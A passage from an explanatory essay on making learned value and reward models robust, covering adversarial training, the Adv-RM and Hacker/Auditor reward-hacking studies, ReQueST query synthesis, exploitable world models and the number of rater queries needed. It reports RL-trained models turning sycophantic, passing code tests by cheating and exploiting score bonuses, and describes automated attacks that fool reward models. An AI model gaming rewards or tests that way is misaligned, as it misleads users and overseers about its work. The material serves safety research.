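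Other replies question how much the problem matters. Paul Christiano, in a comment on the Arbital article, agrees that a system built to maximize one thing except for a list of forbidden cases looks doomed, but he expects sensible designers to build something else. The article's author answers that the alternatives would probably also end up maximizing something over a rich space. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI needs to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. In the example with 1,000 groups, that would mean ignoring the groups the optimizer can't reach. But the essay acknowledges that the concern about nearest unblocked strategies remains. Even Arbital's *Patch resistance* says that a problem can resist simple fixes and still be solvable.

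### People as attackers

Experiments can show how far corrections generalize in practice. In an early experiment at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022) trained a classifier to block any sentence that would add a physical injury to a story, then hired people to try to write injury scenes it would miss.

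The attacks came in three rounds. Contractors first wrote examples unaided. The language model GPT-3 then paraphrased some of these. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score. The team added about 19,000 of these texts to the training data. Afterwards, the average time contractors needed to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

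Attacks that beat the final classifier worked almost as well on earlier versions, so retraining probably had not created many new errors. On about 100,000 ordinary samples, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after adversarial training.

Redwood Research later judged the project much less favourably. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* reports that a Redwood researcher spent about 40 minutes on an attack and produced a text in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, which the classifier gave a 0.10% probability of containing an injury. The contractors had mostly found borderline cases, because the team had asked them to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. The team also suspects that the classifier learned to recognize signs of these attacks without becoming more reliable elsewhere. It recommends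 training on the worst failures and retraining much more often.

For a value model, this suggests rewarding attackers for the size of the mistake they find. A future that the model scores 90 and should score 85 counts as a wrong high score, but it is far more important to find one that the model scores 80 and should score −50.

### Attacking reward models automatically

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated both the search and the corrections. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write answers that one value model rates highly and a second rates poorly. Write R₁ for the score from the value model under attack and R₂ for the score from the second one, with both adjusted to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker tries to maximize

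R₁ − λ × R₂

as long as R₁ stays above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt. The constant λ is about 10. An answer with scores of 1 and −2 therefore earns the attacker 21 points, while one that both models score at 3 earns −27. This steers the search towards answers that are probably bad, and away from good answers with high scores.

Adding the second model made the search much more successful. In a controlled test with a gold model standing in for people, the team looked for answers that the attacked model scored above average and the gold model scored at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM found such an answer for each of the 128 test prompts. Ordinary optimization of the attacked model's score, continued for three times as long as was useful, found one for about 1% of the prompts. The answers it produced often had minor quirks, such as too much formatting,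 but were otherwise good.

The team then attacked three leading reward models. An attack counted as successful if the reward model scored the attacker's answer higher but a judge preferred the other one. Four people judged 50 samples for each method, and two language models judged a larger set. The table shows the success rates as judged by the people and by one of the language models, Llama 405B.

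| Reward model under attack | Ordinary optimization, human judges | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 24% | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 79% | 82% |

The first model could give a high score to text that repeated the prompt, the second to long text with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text with missing punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another.

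To correct a value model, the team paired each successful attack with an above-average ordinary answer and labelled the ordinary one as better, without having a person judge the pairs. Adding about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and retraining made the model harder to attack, and after two rounds the attack stopped working. If 1,000 examples can stop an attack that had succeeded nearly every time, the corrections must generalize to new answers of the same kind. But adding more examples made later results worse, probably because the attacks were too similar to each other.

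Chatbots trained against the retrained models also kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against ordinary value models. In the controlled test, the best gold score rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that the score no longer fell much afterwards. The whole procedure took 672 hours of processor time instead of 224. The improvement barely showed on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, where the retrained model scored 84.0% and the ordinary one 83.3%.

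*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found a similar gap between accuracy and robustness. Chatbots trained against adversarially trained value models drifted less from the original system than those trained against an ordinary value model, and an AI judge preferred their answers. This was true even for chatbots trained against the value model with the strongest adversarial training, which fitted held-out data worse than the ordinary one.

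Adv-RM finds mistakes only where its two value models disagree, so it would miss future C, which every model overrates. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also mention an older proposal, which they expect would be expensive, to search for cases where a reward model and human annotators disagree. That search could find C because it compares the model's ratings with people's.

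### Exploits that survive retraining

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to such corrections when optimization continues. They trained a language model, the Hacker, to get high scores from a fixed value model. A second program, the Auditor, learned to use the numbers the value model computes internally to recognize answers that exploit it. The Hacker received more reward if the Auditor judged its answers genuine, so each had to keep adapting to the other.

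They then compared several ways of using what the search found. One was to retrain the value model on the Hacker's answers. Another was to leave the value model unchanged and lower the score of any answer that the Auditor rated as suspect. In the sycophancy test, they multiplied each answer's score by the square of the Auditor's estimated probability that the answer was genuine. An answer with a probability of 0.9 keeps 81% of its score, and one with 0.2 keeps 4%.

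The table gives results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing a programming test by cheating.

| Training | Sycophancy | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34% | 4% |
| Ordinary value model | 68% | 57% |
| Value model retrained with Adv-RM | 48% | 36% |
| Value model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43% | 32% |
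| Ordinary value model with the Auditor | 36% | 18% |

Retraining on the Hacker's answers removed about three quarters of the rise in sycophancy and a little under half of the rise in code gaming. Beigi and colleagues conclude that a retrained value model is a one-time fix that an optimizer can eventually get around. They attribute the weaker result for Adv-RM to its two value models learning the same biases from the same data, a blind spot that its inventors describe.

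The experiment also measured how well a defence against one exploit works against others. An Auditor trained on excessively long answers reduced sycophancy on another model from 72% to 42%, close to the 38% reached by an Auditor trained on sycophancy. But an Auditor trained on sycophancy reduced code gaming only from 61% to 48%, while one trained on code gaming reduced it to 20%. So one correction may fix many related groups of overrated futures and do little for the rest. In the example, a model that had learned to reject drugged contentment might also reject brain surgery with the same aim, but still overrate a future in which nobody can emigrate.

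*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran the full cycle of judging, retraining and optimizing four times, with a gold model in place of human raters. In each round, the gold model compared pairs of a small language model's answers to 1,000 instructions. Overoptimization tended to decrease from round to round. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every version of the experiment.

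In that experiment, training on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than keeping only part of them, possibly because new data can otherwise displace old corrections. Starting each round from the original language model was also more reliable than continuing from the previous round's model, which often failed to recover from early overoptimization. But the queries were typical answers from the current system, so searching for its highest-scoring answers might have found problems that these rounds missed.

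### When the later optimizer searches harder

If a search finds no futures that the model overrates, that is only weak evidence that a stronger optimizer won't find any. Suppose a system produces a certain kind of overrated future once in a million outputs. A search that examines 10,000 outputs has about a 1% chance of finding one. An optimizer that later examines ten million will almost certainly find one, and will choose it if it scores highest.

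In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model write up to 512 solutions to each problem and used a reward model to pick the best. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose to 79% as the number of solutions increased, then fell to 72% at 512. On a set of difficult reasoning problems, it fell from a peak of 17% to 2%. Testing only up to the peak would have suggested that more search gives better answers. Yu and colleagues consider it intractable to describe every possible way of exploiting a reward model.

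The method of search matters as well as its size. In the controlled test of Adv-RM, an attack that swaps words for synonyms never found a severely overrated answer, and ordinary optimization almost never did, but Adv-RM succeeded on every prompt. Either of the first two results alone could have been mistaken for evidence that the value model was reliable. Similarly, Adv-RM's failure after two rounds of retraining shows only that the retrained model resists Adv-RM. In Beigi and colleagues' tests, a chatbot optimized against such a model was still sycophantic 48% of the time.

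The search should therefore be stronger than the optimizer that will use the value model. Beigi and colleagues rely on this when they stop updating the Auditor before the final training, arguing that ordinary optimization puts less pressure on it than a Hacker trained to deceive it does. Engineers can also give the search advantages that the later optimizer won't have, such as extra computing time or suggestions from human experts. But they need to search again whenever the optimizer becomes more capable or gains new options, as the programmers in Arbital's story discovered. A search limited to the thirty yes/no questions would also miss any danger that depends on something the questions don't cover.

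### Futures that mislead the raters

Even a strong search depends on raters recognizing a bad future when they see one. A bad future can score highly because the value model wrongly predicts what raters would say, or because it correctly predicts that they will approve. The loop corrects only the first error. It can make the second worse, because each mistaken approval goes into the training data as a correct answer.

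Suppose a search finds 1,100 high-scoring futures, of which 100 are good and 1,000 are bad. Raters reject 990 of the bad ones but approve the other ten, because the descriptions dwell on how content people are and barely mention that a drug in the water keeps them that way. If the rejections lower the scores of those 990 futures enough to rule them out, 110 candidates remain, and the share of bad ones falls from 91% to 9%. But the raters were misled by the descriptions of all ten remaining bad futures, so showing the same descriptions to more raters like them will not help much. And if a misleading description makes a future sound better than any honest description does, the optimizer will select one of those ten.

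The measured success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward depended heavily on the judge. Human judges rated 83% of Adv-RM's attacks successful, while Llama 405B rated only 24% successful. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the adversarial answers may fool AI judges too. A project that used Llama 405B as its rater would have recorded many of these answers as good. People easily caught gibberish in a chatbot's answers, but they may do no better than an AI judge when a search finds a description of the next century with a subtle flaw.

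Letting AI systems supply all the corrections is also risky. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reviews methods that update the value model and the system it scores together, including one that treats them as opponents in a game and doesn't need new human answers at every step. The survey warns that the two can settle on a shared exploit, after which training no longer pushes either one to change. It recommends tying the process to preferences from outside the loop.

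Raters would be harder to mislead if the program that searches for high scores did not also write the descriptions they read. A separate team could try to find what each description leaves out before the raters vote. A project can also mix in futures with a known hidden flaw and count how many the raters approve. If they miss 30% of the planted flaws, they will probably miss at least as large a share of the flaws in futures that a search selected for their appeal.

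## Generating futures to ask about: the ReQueST experiments

Some of the most informative futures for training a value model are disasters, which nobody wants to cause just to ask people about them. In 2019, Reddy and colleagues proposed generating such futures instead. Their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), uses a generator, a model that has learned to produce realistic courses of events. Raters judge these generated futures, and the agent starts to act only once they are satisfied with the value model. DeepMind, where several of the researchers worked, gives the examples of driving a robot into a ditch and writing an embarrassing email to one's boss in its summary, *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019). An agent that learned only from its own experience would have to do these things before people could tell it they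 were bad.

### Four rules and one penalty

One part of the generator produces plausible starting situations, and the other predicts what happens after each action. Both can learn from recordings of an agent acting at random, without a rater.

The value model is an ensemble of four neural networks that classify each step of a trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral. Each class has a fixed score. In one test, the scores are 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral, so a step that is 80% likely to be good and 20% likely to be unsafe scores 0.8 − 2 = −1.2.

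Ideally, the program would ask the question whose answer would most improve the agent's later performance. Reddy and colleagues could not calculate this, because it requires averaging over every possible trajectory and knowing where the agent will operate. They used four simpler acquisition rules, each of which produces its own queries:

- The uncertainty rule looks for futures on which the four networks disagree. Its measure of disagreement is mathematically equal to the mutual information calculated earlier for futures A, B and C.
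- The highest-score rule looks for futures that the value model may be overrating.
- The lowest-score rule looks for disasters to add to the training data.
- The novelty rule looks for futures unlike those already judged, whatever their score. It is meant for the early stages, when the networks' disagreement is still a poor guide.

For each rule, the program searches for the trajectory τ that maximizes

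J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J is the rule's measure of usefulness, p is the trajectory's probability under the generator, and λ determines how much realism counts. Suppose one candidate has a usefulness of 0.5 and a probability of one in a million, and another has a usefulness of 0.3 and a probability of one in a hundred. With λ = 0.01, their totals are 0.36 and 0.25, so the program asks about the less realistic one. With λ = 0.1, the totals are −0.88 and −0.16, so it asks about the more realistic one.

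Choosing λ is harder for long futures. A trajectory's log probability is a sum over its steps, whereas the uncertainty rule averages over them. If an unusual future is half as likely as an ordinary one at every step, its extra penalty is about 7λ after ten steps and 69λ after a hundred, but the most it can gain from the uncertainty rule stays the same. A value of λ that works for short clips could therefore exclude every unusual future that lasts a century.

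Without a penalty, informative queries can be bizarre. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) gives the example of a car that drives off the road and then reverses to its starting point. The paper's remedy is to sample value functions that fit the answers so far, select two, and show the rater the best trajectory under each. Every query then shows what somebody with plausible values might do. But raters see only futures that are best under some sampled value function, so they never see outcomes that score poorly under all of them.

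### Three simulated tests

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated raters on three tasks, with three runs of each.

The first task takes place on a square with a goal region towards the lower left and a trap towards the upper right. The agent starts in the lower left corner during training, but in the test it starts in the upper right corner and has to get around the trap. Two comparison methods used only questions about what an agent did from the training start, as it either followed the current value model or moved at random. Their value models recognized none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's value model recognized every unsafe state, and its agents never entered the trap.

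The queries also corrected an error that an optimizer would have exploited. The program began with a few demonstrations that led up and to the right towards the goal, and the value model extrapolated from them, giving even higher scores to points further in that direction. The first highest-score queries were therefore in the upper right corner of the square, and the simulated rater marked them as neutral. After a few more queries, the highest-score rule selected points inside the goal, the lowest-score rule selected points inside the trap, and the uncertainty rule selected points along the edges of both.

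However, this task was very easy for the generator, because each query was a single step that could end anywhere on the square and the researchers wrote the rule of motion by hand. The result shows that a rater can teach a value model about a danger the agent has never encountered, as long as the generator can depict it.

Another task was to recognize handwritten digits. The training images contained only the digits 5 to 9, and the test used 0 to 4. ReQueST generated new images for the simulated rater to label, and the resulting model did much better than one trained on labels for the original images.

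Car Racing, a video game seen from above, was the only task in which the generator had to learn how a world changes over time. The car earns points for reaching new stretches of road and loses them for driving on the grass. Training and testing used the same starting situations, yet ReQueST did better than both comparison methods, mostly because those methods' queries were repetitive and rarely showed the car off the road.

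Generated queries seem to help only when real experience leaves out something important. When Reddy and colleagues tested the navigation and digit models in the same situations as in training, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods, and sometimes worse. In those tests, real examples were more useful than generated ones.

### Which rule helped where

Part of the benefit came from the acquisition rules, not just the generator. In Car Racing, choosing queries with the rules clearly beat drawing them at random from the generator, and on the other two tasks it led to faster learning. Reddy and colleagues then removed one rule at a time and also tried different values of λ.

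| Task | Best λ | Effect of removing a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Intermediate | Removing uncertainty hurt. Removing novelty hurt early on but helped later. |
| Navigation | 0 | Removing uncertainty hurt. Removing any one of the others did not. |
| Car Racing | ∞ | Removing the lowest-score rule hurt most. |

When λ = ∞, the program can choose only the actions, and the generator determines everything that follows. When λ = 0, the program can also place the agent in states that no action would reach. In the navigation task, the researchers tried only these two extremes, and they designed the task so that λ = 0 should work and λ = ∞ should fail. In Car Racing, queries generated without the penalty looked less realistic, and a person might have found them hard to judge.

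The novelty rule often produced futures that differed from the labelled ones in ways that did not matter. In the digit task, its images were far from the labelled ones by its distance measure but looked like the same few digits. In Car Racing, where the recorded car was usually moving, the most novel behaviour was to stay parked. With λ = 0, the rule sent the car towards the white void at the edge of the map.

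Removing the highest-score rule did no harm in the navigation task, even though that rule had exposed the mistake in the upper right corner. The novelty rule also selected the corners of the square, so it could have exposed the same mistake. And the comparison measured average accuracy over states spread evenly across the square, so a rule that found a few badly overrated states would improve the result only a little.

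### Tests with human raters

DeepMind named more realistic 3D worlds as a next step. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) used a 3D environment and replaced the simulated raters with people. The agent moved around an arena with two apples in the open and a third behind a gate, which opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

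Twenty contractors, instructed to avoid the danger, spent eight hours each exploring the arena, and the team trained the generator on the resulting 15,000 recordings. Making the recordings took sixteen times as much human work as rating the generated clips, which took only ten hours. Raters used a reward sketch, a curve drawn with the mouse that shows how well things are going at each moment of a clip.

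The first 500 sketches were for clips of random actions. For the next 200, the team used only two of ReQueST's rules, generating 100 clips with high predicted scores and 100 with low ones. The agent's performance stopped improving after roughly 250 sketches.

Training this way led to between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning. Even in the best case, the standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. All of the falls in ReQueST's training happened because contractors made mistakes while exploring. The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent, which received the true rewards, ate all three. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half of its episodes.

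In another version of the arena, the standard agent's reward depended on the distance between two red blocks. It pushed the blocks apart to get the maximum reward and barely attempted the task. ReQueST's agent got its scores from the value model, so it had no incentive to push the blocks apart, and it was the only agent that could do the task.

The type of judgment mattered too. In a separate experiment, raters only labelled moments as good, neutral or unsafe, and "good" meant the agent had just eaten an apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed this, and the resulting agent barely managed to eat one apple. Sketches worked better because they also gave credit for getting closer to an apple. Similarly, if few of the available futures are good, raters might teach a value model more by judging progress towards good futures than by judging only how each future ends.

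But rewarding progress caused a new problem. Ratings in the sketches were highest when the agent was next to an apple, so its best strategy would have been to stand there without eating it. To prevent this, Rahtz and colleagues added a bonus for any sudden drop from a high score, which happens when an apple disappears. The agent sometimes collected the bonus repeatedly by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away. The search for high-scoring clips could not have exposed this trick because it had used the value model without the bonus. To expose such tricks, the search needs to optimize exactly the same score that the agent will use.

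Poor image quality also affected the judgments. Apples shimmered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. Raters were told to draw a zero if they could not tell what was happening, which was also the rating for a clear view with no apple. The value model could therefore learn to treat an unintelligible scene as an ordinary one. Dropping such queries from the data would be safer, as Christiano and colleagues did when raters could not compare two clips.

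### Playing inside the generator

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) later adapted ReQueST's approach to comparisons between two generated trajectories. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues object that both methods keep the user in a long loop of searching, judging and retraining. In their method, DROPJ, a person plays inside the generator for a few minutes and deliberately does unsafe things. The program then randomly picks pairs of clips from recordings of this play for a person to compare.

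Kazantzidis and colleagues tested this method with real users on Car Racing and on a harder version with potholes and other cars. The method took much less computing time than other ways of generating queries and could also improve the agent's performance. A person at the controls can go straight to a danger that a search might take a long time to find, but may never think of other dangers.

Users also gave reasons for their choices. If one clip was unsafe, the value model learned to predict a stronger preference for the other clip than if both were safe and the user liked one more. The paper suggests, for example, a target probability of 100% in the first case and 75% in the second. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a score difference of 1.1 gives 75%, but no finite difference gives 100%, so training keeps pushing the scores of safe and unsafe clips apart. In the experiments, giving reasons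 could make the agent safer, but sometimes made it slower or less safe in another way.

If both clips are unsafe, the simplest version of DROPJ records a tie and doesn't collect a judgment about which is worse. That would be a serious flaw in a model of whole futures, because the model would learn nothing from comparing a mild harm with a catastrophe.

*CRED* (2026) varies the setting of a query as well as the behaviour in it, because two value functions may rank the same behaviour highest in one setting and different behaviours highest in another. It searches over settings. For each one, it samples value functions that fit the answers so far, finds the behaviour each ranks highest, and picks the most informative pair of behaviours. For possible futures, this could mean asking about the same monitoring policy in peacetime and during an epidemic.

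Large pretrained models can also write queries. *PRIMT* (2025) uses them to create trajectories, identify the steps that explain a preference, and edit one of those steps so that the preference should reverse. Pairs of futures made this way could show that freedom to emigrate, and not some other difference, made one future better. But the method assumes that the edited step was responsible, so on a moral question a person would have to confirm that the edit changed their preference.

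### Futures the generator cannot depict

A search can only find futures that the generator can produce. The digit task avoided this problem because Reddy and colleagues trained the generator on images of all ten digits to simplify the experiment. The generator had therefore seen the digits 0 to 4, which were missing from the simulated rater's original data. The test shows that ReQueST can find queries missing from the rated data, but it does not show that ReQueST can produce a kind of future missing from all the data.

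Rahtz and colleagues came closer to testing this. They removed every recording in which a contractor had fallen or touched a block, trained a new generator on the rest, and collected new sketches. The resulting agent was about as safe as the earlier one. Raters had instructions to give the lowest rating as soon as the agent got too close to the edge, and a generator can show the edge without being trained on any falls.

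This works only for dangers that people can see coming. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the change from safe to unsafe is almost instantaneous. A government that postpones one election after another gives raters something to object to before it abolishes elections, but an accident with a dangerous pathogen might happen without any earlier step they could object to.

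More varied data would raise the limit. Agents acting at random explore only a little of their environment, so *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (2025) trains an agent to seek out situations where the generator is uncertain, then uses the recordings to improve the generator. This is practical in a video game, but an agent can't collect recordings of the next century. A project with an exact simulator doesn't need a learned generator. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022) ran ReQueST with a physics simulation instead, but no such simulation exists for a society.

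The realism penalty makes gaps in the data more serious because it cannot distinguish futures that are impossible from those that have never happened. Suppose a generator learned from histories in which people could leave every heavily monitored society. It would give a heavily monitored society that people could not leave a probability close to zero, so any substantial λ would steer the search away from such societies. Setting λ to zero would let the search reach them, but it would also let in many futures that make no sense.

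### When the generator is wrong

ReQueST's agent also uses the generator to plan. It simulates possible sequences of actions, picks the one with the highest predicted score, and carries out the beginning of it. An error in the generator can cause harm even if the value model is perfect, because the plan can lead to a different future from the one raters saw and approved. Asking more people about the generated future would not reveal the error.

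*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) analyses this problem. Its "world model" is the part of a generator that predicts what each action leads to. Following Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, it calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the second is actually better. If the system can use every small random variation on some policy, the only unexploitable world models are those that rank all the policies correctly and those that rate them all equally good. The same is true if the system may use only policies close to the best, or only nearly deterministic ones.

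If the set of policies is finite, a safe but imperfect value model usually exists. The new paper adds a condition that the original theorem left out. With only two policies, for example, a value model can only rank them correctly, rank them in reverse or score them equally. The paper also shows that, even with this condition, a finite set of policies does not guarantee a safe but imperfect world model.

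Since small reversals may not matter, the paper also calculates how far ahead a system can plan before large ones become possible. Suppose every step is worth between 0 and 1. Write δ for the largest error in the probability that the world model gives to any event at the next step, and ε for the size of reversal we can tolerate. A reversal is too large if the two policies differ by more than ε in reality and by more than ε the other way in the world model. This cannot happen if the planning horizon is at most

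H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

For ε = 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. If each step is a year and the yearly probabilities are off by at most 1 percentage point, the safe horizon is 11 years. A horizon of 100 years would require errors of at most about 0.01 percentage points. Tolerating reversals of 10 points instead of 1 would raise that limit only to about 0.11 percentage points. These are effective horizons, which give later years gradually less weight. They also describe the worst case, so a particular world model might be safe for much longer. But no forecaster can predict a society's next year nearly that accurately, so this theorem cannot guarantee that century-long plans are safe.

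Even short episodes can be too long for a generator to simulate well. Rahtz and colleagues explain that running a finished agent inside the generator could in principle show whether it is safe to use, but their generator did not stay coherent for a whole episode or match the actual arena closely enough. They instead chose the value model's settings according to how well the agent did in the actual arena, which they acknowledge would not be an option in the real world.

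People may be able to correct the generator as well as the value model. In *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026), raters choose the more realistic of two generated trajectories, rather than the better one. If a faulty generator lets an agent pass through the walls of a maze, raters asked which trajectory is better may prefer the shortcut, and training on that answer would reinforce the error.

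RENEW concentrates its queries on situations where several versions of the generator disagree. In ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 88% to 97%, compared with 93% when the starting situations were random. On one puzzle game, random queries made the generator worse, while RENEW improved it. These answers came from a program that knew the correct moves. A generator built entirely from comparisons needed about a million of them to match one trained on 1,000 recorded steps.

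Bhamidipaty and colleagues aim to correct only obvious errors, such as objects that pass through walls, which people notice without any training. A generated account of the next century could contain errors that are much harder to notice. For example, it might describe a law making a country richer when that law would actually make it poorer, and most raters would have no way of knowing.

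## How many queries would be enough

A generator can produce new futures without limit, but raters can judge only so many, so a project has to decide when it has asked enough. "Enough" could mean any of three things:

- Low average error: the value model is nearly right, on average, about futures drawn from some fixed source.
- Low error everywhere: the model is nearly right about every possible future.
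- Little loss after optimization: the future that an optimizer picks is worth nearly as much as the best one it could have picked.

Low error everywhere guarantees both low average error and a good choice. If no score is off by more than 5 points, the highest-scoring future is at most 10 points worse than the best one. Low average error doesn't guarantee a good choice or low error everywhere, because an optimizer can select one of the rare futures where the model is wrong. A model can be wrong about almost every future and still lead to a good choice, for example if it scores the best future correctly and every other future far too low.

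### If nothing connects one future to another

If we assume nothing about people's values except that raters report them accurately, we would have to ask about every future to know which one is best. For any future that raters have not judged, there is a possible value function that matches all their answers and ranks that future above every other, and another that matches the same answers and ranks it below every other. A cleverer acquisition rule doesn't help, because this is true whatever answers the project collects. In the thirty-question world, it is still true when raters have judged all but one of the 1.07 billion futures.

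If the value of each future is independent of all the others, the chance that 10,000 judged futures include the best one is only about 1 in 107,000. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) gives a more extreme example, in which the options are the points on a line from 0 to 1. A single point, equally likely to be anywhere on the line, gives a reward of 1, and the rest give nothing. An algorithm will almost certainly get no reward, however many points it tries.

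A project could settle for a good future instead of the best one. If raters judge 10,000 futures drawn at random and the project picks the one they rate highest, there is about a 5% chance that its choice falls outside the top 0.03% of all futures (0.9997^10,000 ≈ 0.05). This method needs no value model and works whatever structure people's values have. But the chosen future could still be bad if fewer than 0.03% of futures are good.

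### What assumptions buy

To learn anything about unjudged futures, we have to rule out some value functions in advance. Doing so can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. Suppose a rater accepts every level of monitoring up to some limit. Repeatedly asking about the middle of the remaining range, as described earlier, finds that limit to within about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 after ten questions. After 1,000 random questions, the gap between the highest accepted level and the lowest rejected one still averages about 0.002.

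Additive value functions can also be learned from few queries. If a future's value is a weighted sum of 100 features, 100 exact ratings determine all the weights, as long as the rated futures are linearly independent, meaning that no future's list of feature values is a weighted sum of the other lists.

Real ratings contain errors. Suppose each one has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each feature is either present or absent. The best futures to ask about each have about half of the features, mixed so that no two features tend to occur together, because every rating then helps to estimate every weight. With 400 such ratings, each weight has a standard error of 0.5 points. Changing one feature at a time would take about 10,000 ratings for the same precision.

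The table shows how many points of error or loss remain with the mixed design.

| Ratings | Typical error on one future | Error on the worst-predicted future | Average loss after optimization (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.5 | 20 | 8.5 |
| 1,600 | 1.3 | 10 | 4.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.7 |

In the worst-predicted future, the errors in all 100 weights push the score in the same direction. An optimizer that can choose each feature freely loses less than the resulting error in the score, because an error in a weight does harm only if it makes a good feature look bad or a bad one look good. That rarely happens unless the feature is worth close to zero points. The loss reaches its upper limit if every feature is worth about 0.4 points, positive or negative. If every feature were worth at least 2 points in either direction, the average loss after 400 ratings would be less than 0.01.

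### Catastrophes that need a combination

The figures in the table assume that value is additive. Suppose instead that it is additive except for one catastrophe, which happens only when k particular answers occur together. A random future in the thirty-question world contains that combination with probability 1/2^k. On average, raters would need to judge about eight random futures to come across a catastrophe that depends on three answers, about 1,000 if it depends on ten, and about a million if it depends on twenty.

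Once raters have found a catastrophic future, it takes few questions to work out what caused it. If we reversed its thirty answers one after another, the catastrophe would disappear at some step. We can find the answer reversed at that step in five questions by halving the range each time. We then restore that answer, keep it fixed, and repeat the search to find the next one. For a combination of three answers, this takes at most 18 questions, including a check after each round. So most of the questions needed to learn about a large combination are spent finding the first example.

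An interaction can involve many features and still be learned from few queries if we know its form. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, analyse functions whose value depends on whether the number of yes answers within an unknown group of questions is odd or even. In the thirty-question world, thirty queries are enough to identify the group, because changing a single answer shows whether that question belongs to it. Yet expressing all such functions as a steadily rising curve applied to a weighted sum of features would require at least 32,767 features. Nobody's values look like this, but the example shows that the number of queries depends on which alternatives we can rule out, not just on how complicated the true function is.

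### Predicting well and choosing well

Learning theorists use numbers called dimensions to summarize how much uncertainty a set of possible functions leaves. Which dimension matters depends on whether the goal is to predict judgments or to choose a future.

For yes/no judgments, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a set of functions is the size of the largest group of futures that the functions can label with every possible pattern of yes and no. The higher the VC dimension, the more random examples it takes to learn a function from the set with low average error.

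The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced, is the length of the longest sequence of futures in which each one can still be a surprise after the ones before it. A future can be a surprise, at a tolerance of ε, if two of the functions differ by more than ε on it even though the squares of their differences on all the earlier futures add up to at most ε². The name refers to an imaginary opponent, the eluder, who picks the sequence to keep the learner ignorant for as long as possible.

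Suppose we know that at most one of n futures is exceptional. The VC dimension is then 1, because any single future could be exceptional or ordinary, but no two can both be exceptional. The eluder dimension is n, because the next future could still be exceptional however many others raters have called ordinary. Russo and Van Roy use almost the same example to show how different prediction and optimization can be. A model that calls every future ordinary is wrong about at most one of the n futures, so it predicts well without any data. But finding the exceptional future takes about n/2 questions on average, which would be over 500 million in the thirty-question world.

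If the exception is the only catastrophe among otherwise equally good futures, an optimizer can pick any future that raters have approved and lose nothing, but if it is the only good future, an optimizer that stops early will almost certainly miss it.

### A limit on surprises

The eluder dimension also leads to a guarantee. Suppose that raters' answers are exact and that the true value function is one of the functions under consideration. A project can then repeat the following steps:

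1. Find the value functions that match all the answers so far.
2. For each future, calculate the highest value that any of these functions gives it.
3. Pick the future for which that value is highest.
4. If the functions differ by at most ε about this future, stop and choose it. Otherwise, ask raters about it and return to step 1.

When the process stops, no other future can be worth more than the highest value that the functions give the chosen one, and the chosen future's true value is within ε of that, so the project loses at most ε. Each earlier question is about a future whose value could still have been a surprise, so the number of questions can't exceed the eluder dimension. For a weighted sum of 100 features, that means at most 100 questions. If answers contain random errors, the limit is higher, and halving ε roughly quadruples the part that comes from those errors.

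This method resembles the adversarial loop, except that it searches using the highest plausible score instead of the model's best guess. The eluder dimension also helps explain why that loop could take 1,000 rounds to correct 1,000 groups of overrated futures. If the groups are independent, the eluder dimension is at least 1,000.

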